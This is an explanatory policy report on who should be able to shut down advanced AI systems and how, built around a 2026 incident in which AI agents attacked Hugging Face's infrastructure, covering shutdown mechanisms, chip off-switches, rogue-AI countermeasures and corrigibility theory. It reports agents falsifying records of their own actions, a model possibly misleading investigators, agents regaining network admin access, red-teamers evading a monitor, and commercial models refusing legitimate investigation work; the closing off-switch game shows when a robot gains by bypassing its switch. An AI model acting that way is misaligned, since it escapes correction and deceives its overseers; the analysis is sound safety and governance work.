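The investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is OpenAI's own product and was one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

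The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Any body that verifies evidence in an emergency will need its own capable AI system, preferably one not made by the company under investigation.

Haste is also risky, because an inspector sent to confirm a threat by the next morning could easily misread an incident of this size. OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit but agreed to two more, and the extra visits substantially changed the report.

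The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it gave outsiders a lot of raw material. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to compel this if companies refuse. Both assessments are fair, because OpenAI was unusually open about the questions it had agreed to, but a company under suspicion shouldn't choose the questions.

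According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates AI models, warns that without deeper access governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Both groups would presumably do some of this work, so they have a stake in the question, but the July investigation supports their position.

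### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if other companies did not. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

It is unclear whether these evaluators have started work. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. This work may or may not be part of the promised scheme, but it provides much less oversight than having an evaluator on site when an alarm is raised.

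METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests what evaluators could contribute. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in previous outside evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. That assessment, made months before July, holds up well, but it was too general to justify ordering a halt to any particular evaluation.

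An embedded evaluator could make a general warning specific, and might have seen the alert of 27 June the same day. That would help a government only if the evaluator were free to report it. An evaluator who works there with the company's permission, under a confidentiality agreement, may be able to warn only the company. A law could give evaluators the right to report an alarm directly to a named official and protect them from dismissal for doing so. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wants compulsory independent testing and third-party audits, which would at least prevent companies from refusing them.

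### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access to logs and weights | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Highest | Minutes, if staff recognise the danger | None | To its owners, and to courts afterwards |
| Minister or agency | Through the company | Mostly borrowed | Hours to days | From the company, but not from politics | To voters and the legislature |
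| Court | What the parties submit | Little | Hours for an interim order, otherwise weeks or months | High | Published reasons and appeals |
| Independent expert board | Whatever the law grants | High, if it can recruit | Days, unless members are on call | Depends on who can dismiss the members | Indirect |
| National AI security institute | Mostly by agreement with companies | High | Days to weeks | Partial | Through its minister |
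| International body | Whatever states allow | Nobody has built it yet | Weeks to years | From any one company, but not from member states | To member states |

Senator John Kennedy would leave the decision to the developer, which makes sense for the first few minutes, when nobody else can act. Companies also voluntarily disclose some embarrassing incidents. FOX 13 Seattle reported that on 9 October Anthropic published a list of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including an agent sending a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. But Anthropic chose what to put on the list, and a company should not be the only judge of whether its own model is safe to restart.

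National AI security institutes have the strongest claim to judge technical evidence for a government. Britain's was set up to test models and advise ministers, and cannot order companies to do anything. It would also have conflicts of interest. LawAI (2026) lists it, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August. An institute that tests dangerous models will sometimes have accidents, so this doesn't disqualify it, but another body would have to investigate them.

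An expert board could be formally more independent than an institute, but its independence in practice depends heavily on who can dismiss its members. President Trump removed the vice-chair of the NTSB in 2025, although Congress had designed that agency to be independent.

Air safety nevertheless offers a good way to divide the work. The NTSB finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether other aircraft of that type may fly. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the FAA grounded the type within three days on preliminary evidence, though China and the European Union had already acted. If the FAA had waited for the final Ethiopian report, which appeared in December 2022, the order would have come nearly four years later.

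Following the same pattern, a developer would stop a suspect system in response to its own alarm. The national institute would get the logs within a day or two and certify only what had happened. A minister would then decide whether to make the stop compulsory, and a court would hear the company within about a week. A separate board could spend months on the full investigation. The minister would remain accountable for the decision but would not determine the facts behind it.

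### How international bodies certify a danger

No international body can verify an AI emergency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, four days after the breach was disclosed. An AI system wrote the summary, which carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

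The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would create an agency that could pause a training run if monitoring showed worrying abilities. Its director-general could tighten the limits on training immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approved it. The treaty borrows from nuclear and chemical arms control, where verification has often been slow.

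The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges whether a state has broken its nuclear obligations but leaves enforcement to the UN Security Council. IAEA inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors from 35 states. If the Board finds a breach, it reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. An Iranian exile group revealed the undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, partly because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a settlement.

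In Syria the IAEA lacked access. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in September 2007. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and refused further visits. The IAEA's Board referred the case in June 2011, nearly four years after the bombing, to the Security Council, which was divided and took no action.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a faster procedure on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under the AI treaty draft, a majority of the council would have to approve an inspection before it began. That protects states against frivolous accusations but makes it easier for an accused state's allies to stop an inspection.

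No member used the OPCW's procedure for demanding an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and the government it accused may retaliate with a demand of its own. In Syria the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead. After the attack at Douma on 7 April 2018, its team took a week to reach Damascus and another week to reach the site, because of security problems. The team reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe attackers had used a toxic chemical, but its mandate did not allow it to name them. A separate team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

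At the World Health Organization (WHO), one person, the director-general, decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, with advice from a committee of outside experts. In January 2020 the committee split over the new coronavirus, and the director-general waited a week, until it had met again, before declaring an emergency. In July 2022 he declared one for mpox although most committee members had opposed it. The system can still be slow. The WHO reported Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until August. The WHO also relies on governments for early information, and its recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

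The WHO's arrangement suits an AI emergency best, because one official can act on expert advice within days. The WHO can move quickly partly because a declaration places little burden on governments. States would be much warier of letting one official switch off their companies' systems. A body modelled on the IAEA would be far too slow for an incident like July's, but it could judge longer disputes over whether a state was obeying a moratorium.

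### The fear of emergency powers

Klaassen and Frazier argue on the legal site Lawfare that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. The first criticism is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the secretary of homeland security, than against the proposals as a group, which variously choose a company, a secretary and a British minister. The second is stronger, because the American bill may not cover an unreleased research model, the kind that did most of the damage in July. The third is the most serious, because officials can exploit a vague standard for when a shutdown is justified.

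The title *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* leaves open the possibility that nobody should have that power. But governments can try to shut down an AI without a kill-switch law. The Commerce Department relied on export controls for its order, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the result "a new instrument of state power". It criticized the order for having no independent review and no way to contest its scope.

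The June order followed a quarrel in which, according to an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unilaterally ended the Pentagon's partnership with Anthropic. Adam Thierer predicted in Reason that officials would misuse a shutdown power. Even if they never do, a company that expects the government to use its evidence as a pretext will be slower to share it, and the events of July showed how much depends on companies sharing evidence early.

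Requiring two independent approvals, or "two keys", would make abuse harder. The consultation in the American bill is not a second key, because the secretary can ignore the other two officials and all three serve the same president. A better second key would be a technical body that had to certify the facts before a minister could act. Certification would cause delay, but a law could reduce it by letting the minister act alone for 48 hours. Even with that exception, Anthropic would have received either certification of the facts or an end to the order by the evening of 14 June.

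A short expiry date keeps an AI shutdown order temporary only if someone other than the issuer controls its renewal. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. American presidents can renew national emergencies themselves every year, and they have kept the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years.

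American surveillance law shows how review after the event can work. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court normally hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved all the applications. A court reviewing a shutdown should therefore hear from both the company and the government, and have its own expert to read the logs.

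The July investigation weakens officials' usual objection to publishing their findings, which is that the details would help attackers. METR and Redwood published 91 pages about a hacking campaign 46 days after it began, and they considered few of the redactions important. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The Commerce Department has published nothing comparable about Fable 5.

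## Can a running AI system be turned off in practice?

A company can stop a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did within five hours in June, but nobody can reliably stop every copy once the weights have left those servers. Most practical difficulties arise between these two cases, when an agent has already started other software or a hospital cannot operate without the model.

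### Six places to stop a system

An operator can end one agent's session, cancel its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems), turn off the model for all customers, shut down a cluster of machines, disconnect the network or cut the power. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the operator has prepared and already knows what to stop.

| Where | How fast | What it misses | What else it takes down |
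|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's session | Seconds | Other agents, and jobs this one has already started | The task in hand |
| Credentials and tools | Seconds to hours, since some digital passes work until they expire | Credentials the operator did not issue | Other software that shares them |
| Inference service | Minutes to hours | Copies that other organisations run | Every customer's use of the model |
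| Cluster of machines | Minutes to hours | Copies in other regions | Other work on the same machines |
| Network | Minutes for one site, perhaps days for a country | Whatever keeps running inside the disconnected area | All other traffic |
| Power | Minutes for one site, if the backup supply goes off too | Copies anywhere else | Everything in the building, or everyone on that part of the grid |

Stopping the model does not halt everything an agent has started. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that the agent may have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other services. That work can continue after the model stops responding, so the operator also has to freeze queued tasks and cancel credentials.

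The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But a business can cancel only the credentials it controls. In July OpenAI's agents collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face, and only Hugging Face could cancel those. The four abilities required by the AI Kill Switch Act concern the model and its users, so a company could have all four and still leave stolen credentials valid.

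An agent is also hard to stop if nobody knows whose it is. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that agents are "running loose in our networks" and that nobody can verify who built them, ITPro reports. His Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents.

Unlike the other methods, the physical ones work even if the operator has lost control of the software. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined attack in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out, though the article treats this as science fiction. Agents did regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's network on 19 July, so an operator would be wise to keep a way of disconnecting machines that doesn't depend on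 logging in to them. Cutting the mains supply may not be enough, because large data centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running through a power cut.

The table measures shutdown speed from when somebody decides to act, but detection often takes much longer than the shutdown itself. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have left time for even a slow shutdown, so in that case better detection would have helped more than a faster shutdown.

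### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some automated systems do their damage before people can turn them off. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong with a trading program. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the incident in an October 2013 order.

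Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The old function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

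Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. These emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to start on those as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident. Disconnecting the system would presumably have stopped legitimate orders too, but it would have cost far less than looking for the fault first.

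The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011, already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset financial limit, and required their chief executives to certify the controls every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. European Union trading rules have gone further since 2018, requiring firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once and to be able to tell which algorithm sent each order.

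A developer running thousands of agents could copy most of this. It could cap how much an agent may spend or how many other agents it may start, and automatically cut off any agent that reaches the cap. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule gives staff to rule out a false alarm. Tracing each action to a particular agent would have helped in July, when OpenAI needed days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Deciding what to measure is harder for a developer than for a broker, because no single number captures the danger of an AI agent with internet access the way a sum of money captures nearly all of a broker's danger.

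### Why there is no single plug

Engineers build large online services to survive the loss of a machine or a whole building. If one data centre fails, the software sends traffic to another region and may start new copies of the model there. A-Team Insight warns that this design weakens a shutdown order aimed at one building, because the application may slow down instead of stopping. The developer can turn off this automatic recovery because it controls the service in every region, but a minister with authority in only one country cannot.

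Developers do not control every copy of their models. They sell access through other companies' cloud platforms, and some customers want a copy on a closed network. A shutdown order has to reach these partners too. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to keep control of access and to take particular care where partners have access to the weights. Finding every version takes time even within one company, as OpenAI learned in July when it missed one version of its research model.

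Thieves could move a copy of a model quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, but running a single copy of such a model takes only one or two servers with eight high-end chips each, which would fit in an ordinary company's server room. A thief could also store the weights and run the model later, because stored weights do not use any power or send any traffic that an investigator might notice.

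A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating. *Deployment Corrections* excludes open models from its advice because the restrictions it recommends would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

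A government could still order download sites to remove a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop running it. That would deter casual users and reduce the number of powerful copies, but it wouldn't stop anyone who had kept the files and owned suitable machines.

Small models on phones and laptops are the hardest to find and currently the least dangerous. A phone maker can disable a model built into its own software by sending out an update, but the update will not reach devices that are offline. The maker has no such control over a model that the owner installed.

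### When hospitals and banks depend on the model

Early shutdowns were easy because nobody relied on the systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days in 2022. *Deployment Corrections* uses both cases to argue that companies may hesitate much more once customers have built products on a model. The paper also warns that an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths in some industries.

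An accident with ordinary software is the best guide to how much damage a shutdown could do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many machines stayed down for days because technicians had to repair them one at a time. Restoring a hosted AI model should be easier, since customers need only reconnect. But a bank that had stopped processing payments for a day would still have to clear a backlog and sort out half-finished transactions.

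Closing a whole data centre harms people who have nothing to do with the model. A-Team Insight lists trading systems, trade settlement and compliance archives among the services that may share the building. Isolating only the dangerous workload does less harm to others, but the operator must already know which machines it runs on and what depends on it. Without that knowledge, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down harmless services.

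An operator can reduce the harm by restricting a model in stages. *Deployment Corrections* describes measures such as limiting the number of requests per hour, reducing how much text the model can consider at once, blocking its use of outside tools, and banning particular users. The paper gives the example of a company that raises its limit on requests and then finds people using its model to run autonomous agents for espionage. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, and helps other safety-critical users move to different systems.

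It may be unsafe to exempt approved customers from a shutdown. In the paper's second example, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a more capable one. The company running the more capable model considers leaving it on for approved customers, but turns it off for everybody because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A hospital therefore needs a fallback, because it cannot assume that its importance will protect its access.

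The obvious fallback is an earlier version of the same model, although it may have the same fault. A competitor's model avoids that problem, and Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that businesses should avoid depending on one supplier where they can. But switching takes preparation, and the competitor may not have enough computing power if thousands of customers switch at once. Smaller companies are at greater risk, according to Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. For the most critical work, the last resort is to have people do it by hand, which they need to practise.

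Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies have begun asking AI suppliers for contracts that let them shut systems down themselves. They cannot just unplug a system that is no longer on their premises. Such a contract could let a hospital stop an AI agent working in its own records without waiting for the developer or a minister, and without interrupting service to other hospitals.

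Drills would show whether shutdown measures work. The five-minute shutdowns proposed by ControlAI would at least test the switches. They would show less about how much businesses depend on AI, since many can wait five minutes and would notice a serious problem only after an hour or a day. Individual hospitals and banks could run longer exercises at times they choose, with much less risk than if all of them did so at once.

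Better fallbacks also make a shutdown easier to justify. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency measure if they know society can cope with it. In the earlier example, a $5 billion shutdown was justified if the probability of a real threat was at least 1%. Fallbacks that halved the cost would lower that threshold to 0.5%.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who gains control of a kill switch can use it to cause the disruption its owners fear. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and used the companies' own remote controls to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Staff restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. An AI service that runs hospital records or bank fraud checks would be an attractive target for the same kind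 of attack.

The danger of an attacker misusing a shutdown switch depends on where the switch is and how many systems it controls. A cloud company's administrators can already turn off its servers, so a law requiring the company to keep and test that ability gives an attacker little more to steal. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company. Someone could forge a shutdown order, but the company could detect most forgeries by phoning a known official. It could also require two people to approve a full shutdown. A government console connected to every developer's servers would be much more dangerous, because a single break-in could stop them all.

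Security engineers also have to decide what happens if the switch breaks. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit-breakers to "fail safe", so that a damaged mechanism disconnects the AI. This makes sense against an AI that might sabotage the switch, but it also lets a vandal cause a shutdown by damaging the switch. An experimental agent with internet access should probably disconnect by default, since little is lost if it stops. A model supporting an intensive-care ward needs a working fallback before anyone installs such a switch.

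A malicious shutdown is usually easier to recover from than malicious use of the model, because the weights survive and the operator can restart the service. This is a fair reply to people who reject off switches altogether. It is less convincing when the shutdown is timed to coincide with a military attack, because a few hours of downtime might be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Off-switches inside the chips

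None of the ordinary methods can shut down a stolen or published copy on someone else's machine. A switch in the chip could, because even a stolen model needs hardware. The Center for a New American Security has proposed an "operating licence" for AI chips. Roughly, a protected part of each chip would check for a digitally signed permit that expires after a set time. If the issuer refused to renew the permit, the chip would stop working. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would have to strengthen them against owners determined to bypass them.

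An expiring permit is more robust than a remote "off" command, since disconnecting the chip from the internet only prevents the owner from renewing the permit. But if permits last 30 days, a chip whose permit has just been renewed can run for another month after the government decides to stop it. Hourly permits would shorten that delay but create a worse problem, because a fault at the issuer could shut down every licensed chip in the world within hours.

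A permit also applies to the chip, whatever model is running on it, so officials who did not know which chips held a stolen copy would have to refuse permits to a whole region or type of owner. Chips already in use would mostly be unaffected, as would chips from any country that declined to take part. The system would therefore take years to become useful, which gives governments that want it a reason to start early.

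Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, opposes built-in off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that such a feature would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit in equipment that hospitals and many other businesses use. He compared it to the Clipper chip, encryption hardware with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government proposed in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber did not object to tools that let owners find or wipe their phones, because the owners choose to use them.

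Nvidia's argument that an off switch would create a single point of weakness is strong, since anyone who stole the key used to sign the permits could stop a large share of the world's AI computing. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because foreign customers will hesitate to buy a chip that Washington can turn off. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors a few days before Reber wrote.

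The Chip Security Act, which press coverage often discusses alongside off-switches, would help an authority find a cluster of AI chips but not turn it off, because a chip that reports its location keeps running. The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Companies might track the chips through inspections, signed statements or location signals from the chips. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill, argued that such mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries.

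The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's co-sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Still, the company has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

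The bill had not become law as of 4 December, the date of the latest report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a vote of 42 to 0. By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee then gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. No comparable bill for an off-switch in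 chips has advanced this far.

### When copies run beyond the operator's reach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI hosted, so OpenAI could stop them by turning the models off. An AI that had copied its own weights to computers in many countries would be harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three ways the United States might respond to such an AI alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is spreading worldwide and that officials have established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

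The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold and data centres may have similar protection. The pulses would probably damage the electricity grid badly, and people would need the grid to respond to whatever the AI did next. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this "may not be a viable technical option", which seems to understate the problems.

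Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop directing traffic to one another. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably abroad.
- The organisations that run the internet's central address directory could turn it off. This looks easier, because nine of the 12 are American and the others are in allied countries. But stored copies of the directory would keep many connections working for about a day, and a capable AI could do without it.
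- Engineers could physically disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry most traffic. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it. More than 1,000 exchanges operate worldwide, however, and private cables and satellites would remain.

Any of these measures would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water plants. They would not remove the AI from machines it had already reached, and the people searching for it would have to work without the internet.

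Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer" program would find and delete its copies. He considers this more likely to work than the other two options, and it would do less damage to infrastructure. The hunter could also use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But nobody has built such a program for this purpose, and one with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

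The paper deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, so its pessimistic conclusions don't apply to them. Vermeer thinks local measures would usually be better when officials know where the copies are. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the paper, adds that even partly disrupting networks could slow an AI down. He would shut down power supplies only if humanity's survival were threatened, because the loss of medical care, food and water could affect billions of people. He suggests that if an AI had hidden pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, the surest remedy would be to leave the networks off until people had replaced the equipment.

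That last scenario is speculative. Gruetzemacher himself expects that a large model split across household devices might run with excessive delays. A rogue AI would be far more capable on company or data-centre servers, which investigators have a better chance of finding.

Governments were poorly prepared even to recognise a loss of control over AI when RAND examined the question in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Its recommendations included regular exercises, better tracking of computing resources and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

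RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by this stage.

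The participants prioritized faster analysis of cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan written before a crisis. Vermeer also thinks that planning in advance with other countries would make local and national measures possible, and that these would do less harm than any global measure the United States could take alone. Such a plan would need to cover who can disconnect each large cluster, how officials would reach that person at night, and which hospitals would lose service when the cluster was shut down.

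## Would an advanced AI allow itself to be switched off?

Most leading models of late 2026 nearly always stop when an operator tells them to, if they can check that the order is genuine. Theory gives reasons to expect more resistance from systems that are better at pursuing goals. Nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable agent that is certain to accept a shutdown.

An operator who controls the servers can shut a model down whether or not it cooperates. Cooperation matters when an agent can interfere with the machines or people that would stop it. OpenAI's agents came close to being able to do so in July, when they regained administrator access to part of the company's network. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent them.

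### Why almost any goal could favour staying on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine might have reason to avoid this, because it has to keep running to achieve almost anything. Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee could avoid its off switch without fearing death if it predicted that being switched off would stop it from delivering the coffee.

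The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate aims, such as survival, raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so very different AI systems may all pursue them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument that an AI would resist shutdown considers only one goal at a time. An AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on could help with one while damaging another. He adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. Showing that an AI would resist an ordinary shutdown therefore does not show that it would resist one when its actions were about to cause a disaster.

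The argument does have a gap, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to. It might conclude that its operators have misjudged the situation and that stopping would do more harm than continuing. It would then accept shutdown only if its respect for their wishes outweighed its confidence in its own judgement, and instrumental convergence alone does not settle which is stronger.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument more precise by considering an AI that can either shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in its training. Training gives the AI a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, but many other rules would have produced the same behaviour in training. If a rule makes shutting down the best choice, swapping its score for being off with its score for some state the AI could keep returning to produces a new rule. A sufficiently patient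 AI with the new rule would avoid shutdown. If all the rules that fit the training are equally likely, and there are many such states, most of the rules favour staying on.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need separate training not to steal an unattended albino snake, and modern AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He seems right about this, so the result is poor evidence about how often real models would resist shutdown. He accepts, however, that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests.

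Alexander Turner and colleagues earlier argued that most reward functions favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad replies that we can infer little about how an agent will behave with its actual values from a claim about most of the values it could have had. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, but they also do not know exactly which one they have produced.

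### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how to give an AI a reason to leave its off switch alone. It describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average:

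0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by its own standards if it leaves its off switch working, because the human's veto removes a 20% chance of losing 20.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. She now blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth:

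0.8 × (1 − r) × 10 + 0.2 × r × (−20) = 8 − 12r

This is more than 4 only if r is below one third. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot expects to do more good by bypassing the switch.

A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 expects 10 whether it acts at once or defers to a human who never makes mistakes, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human would wrongly stop the action with probability r, deferring lowers the robot's expected payoff by 10r.

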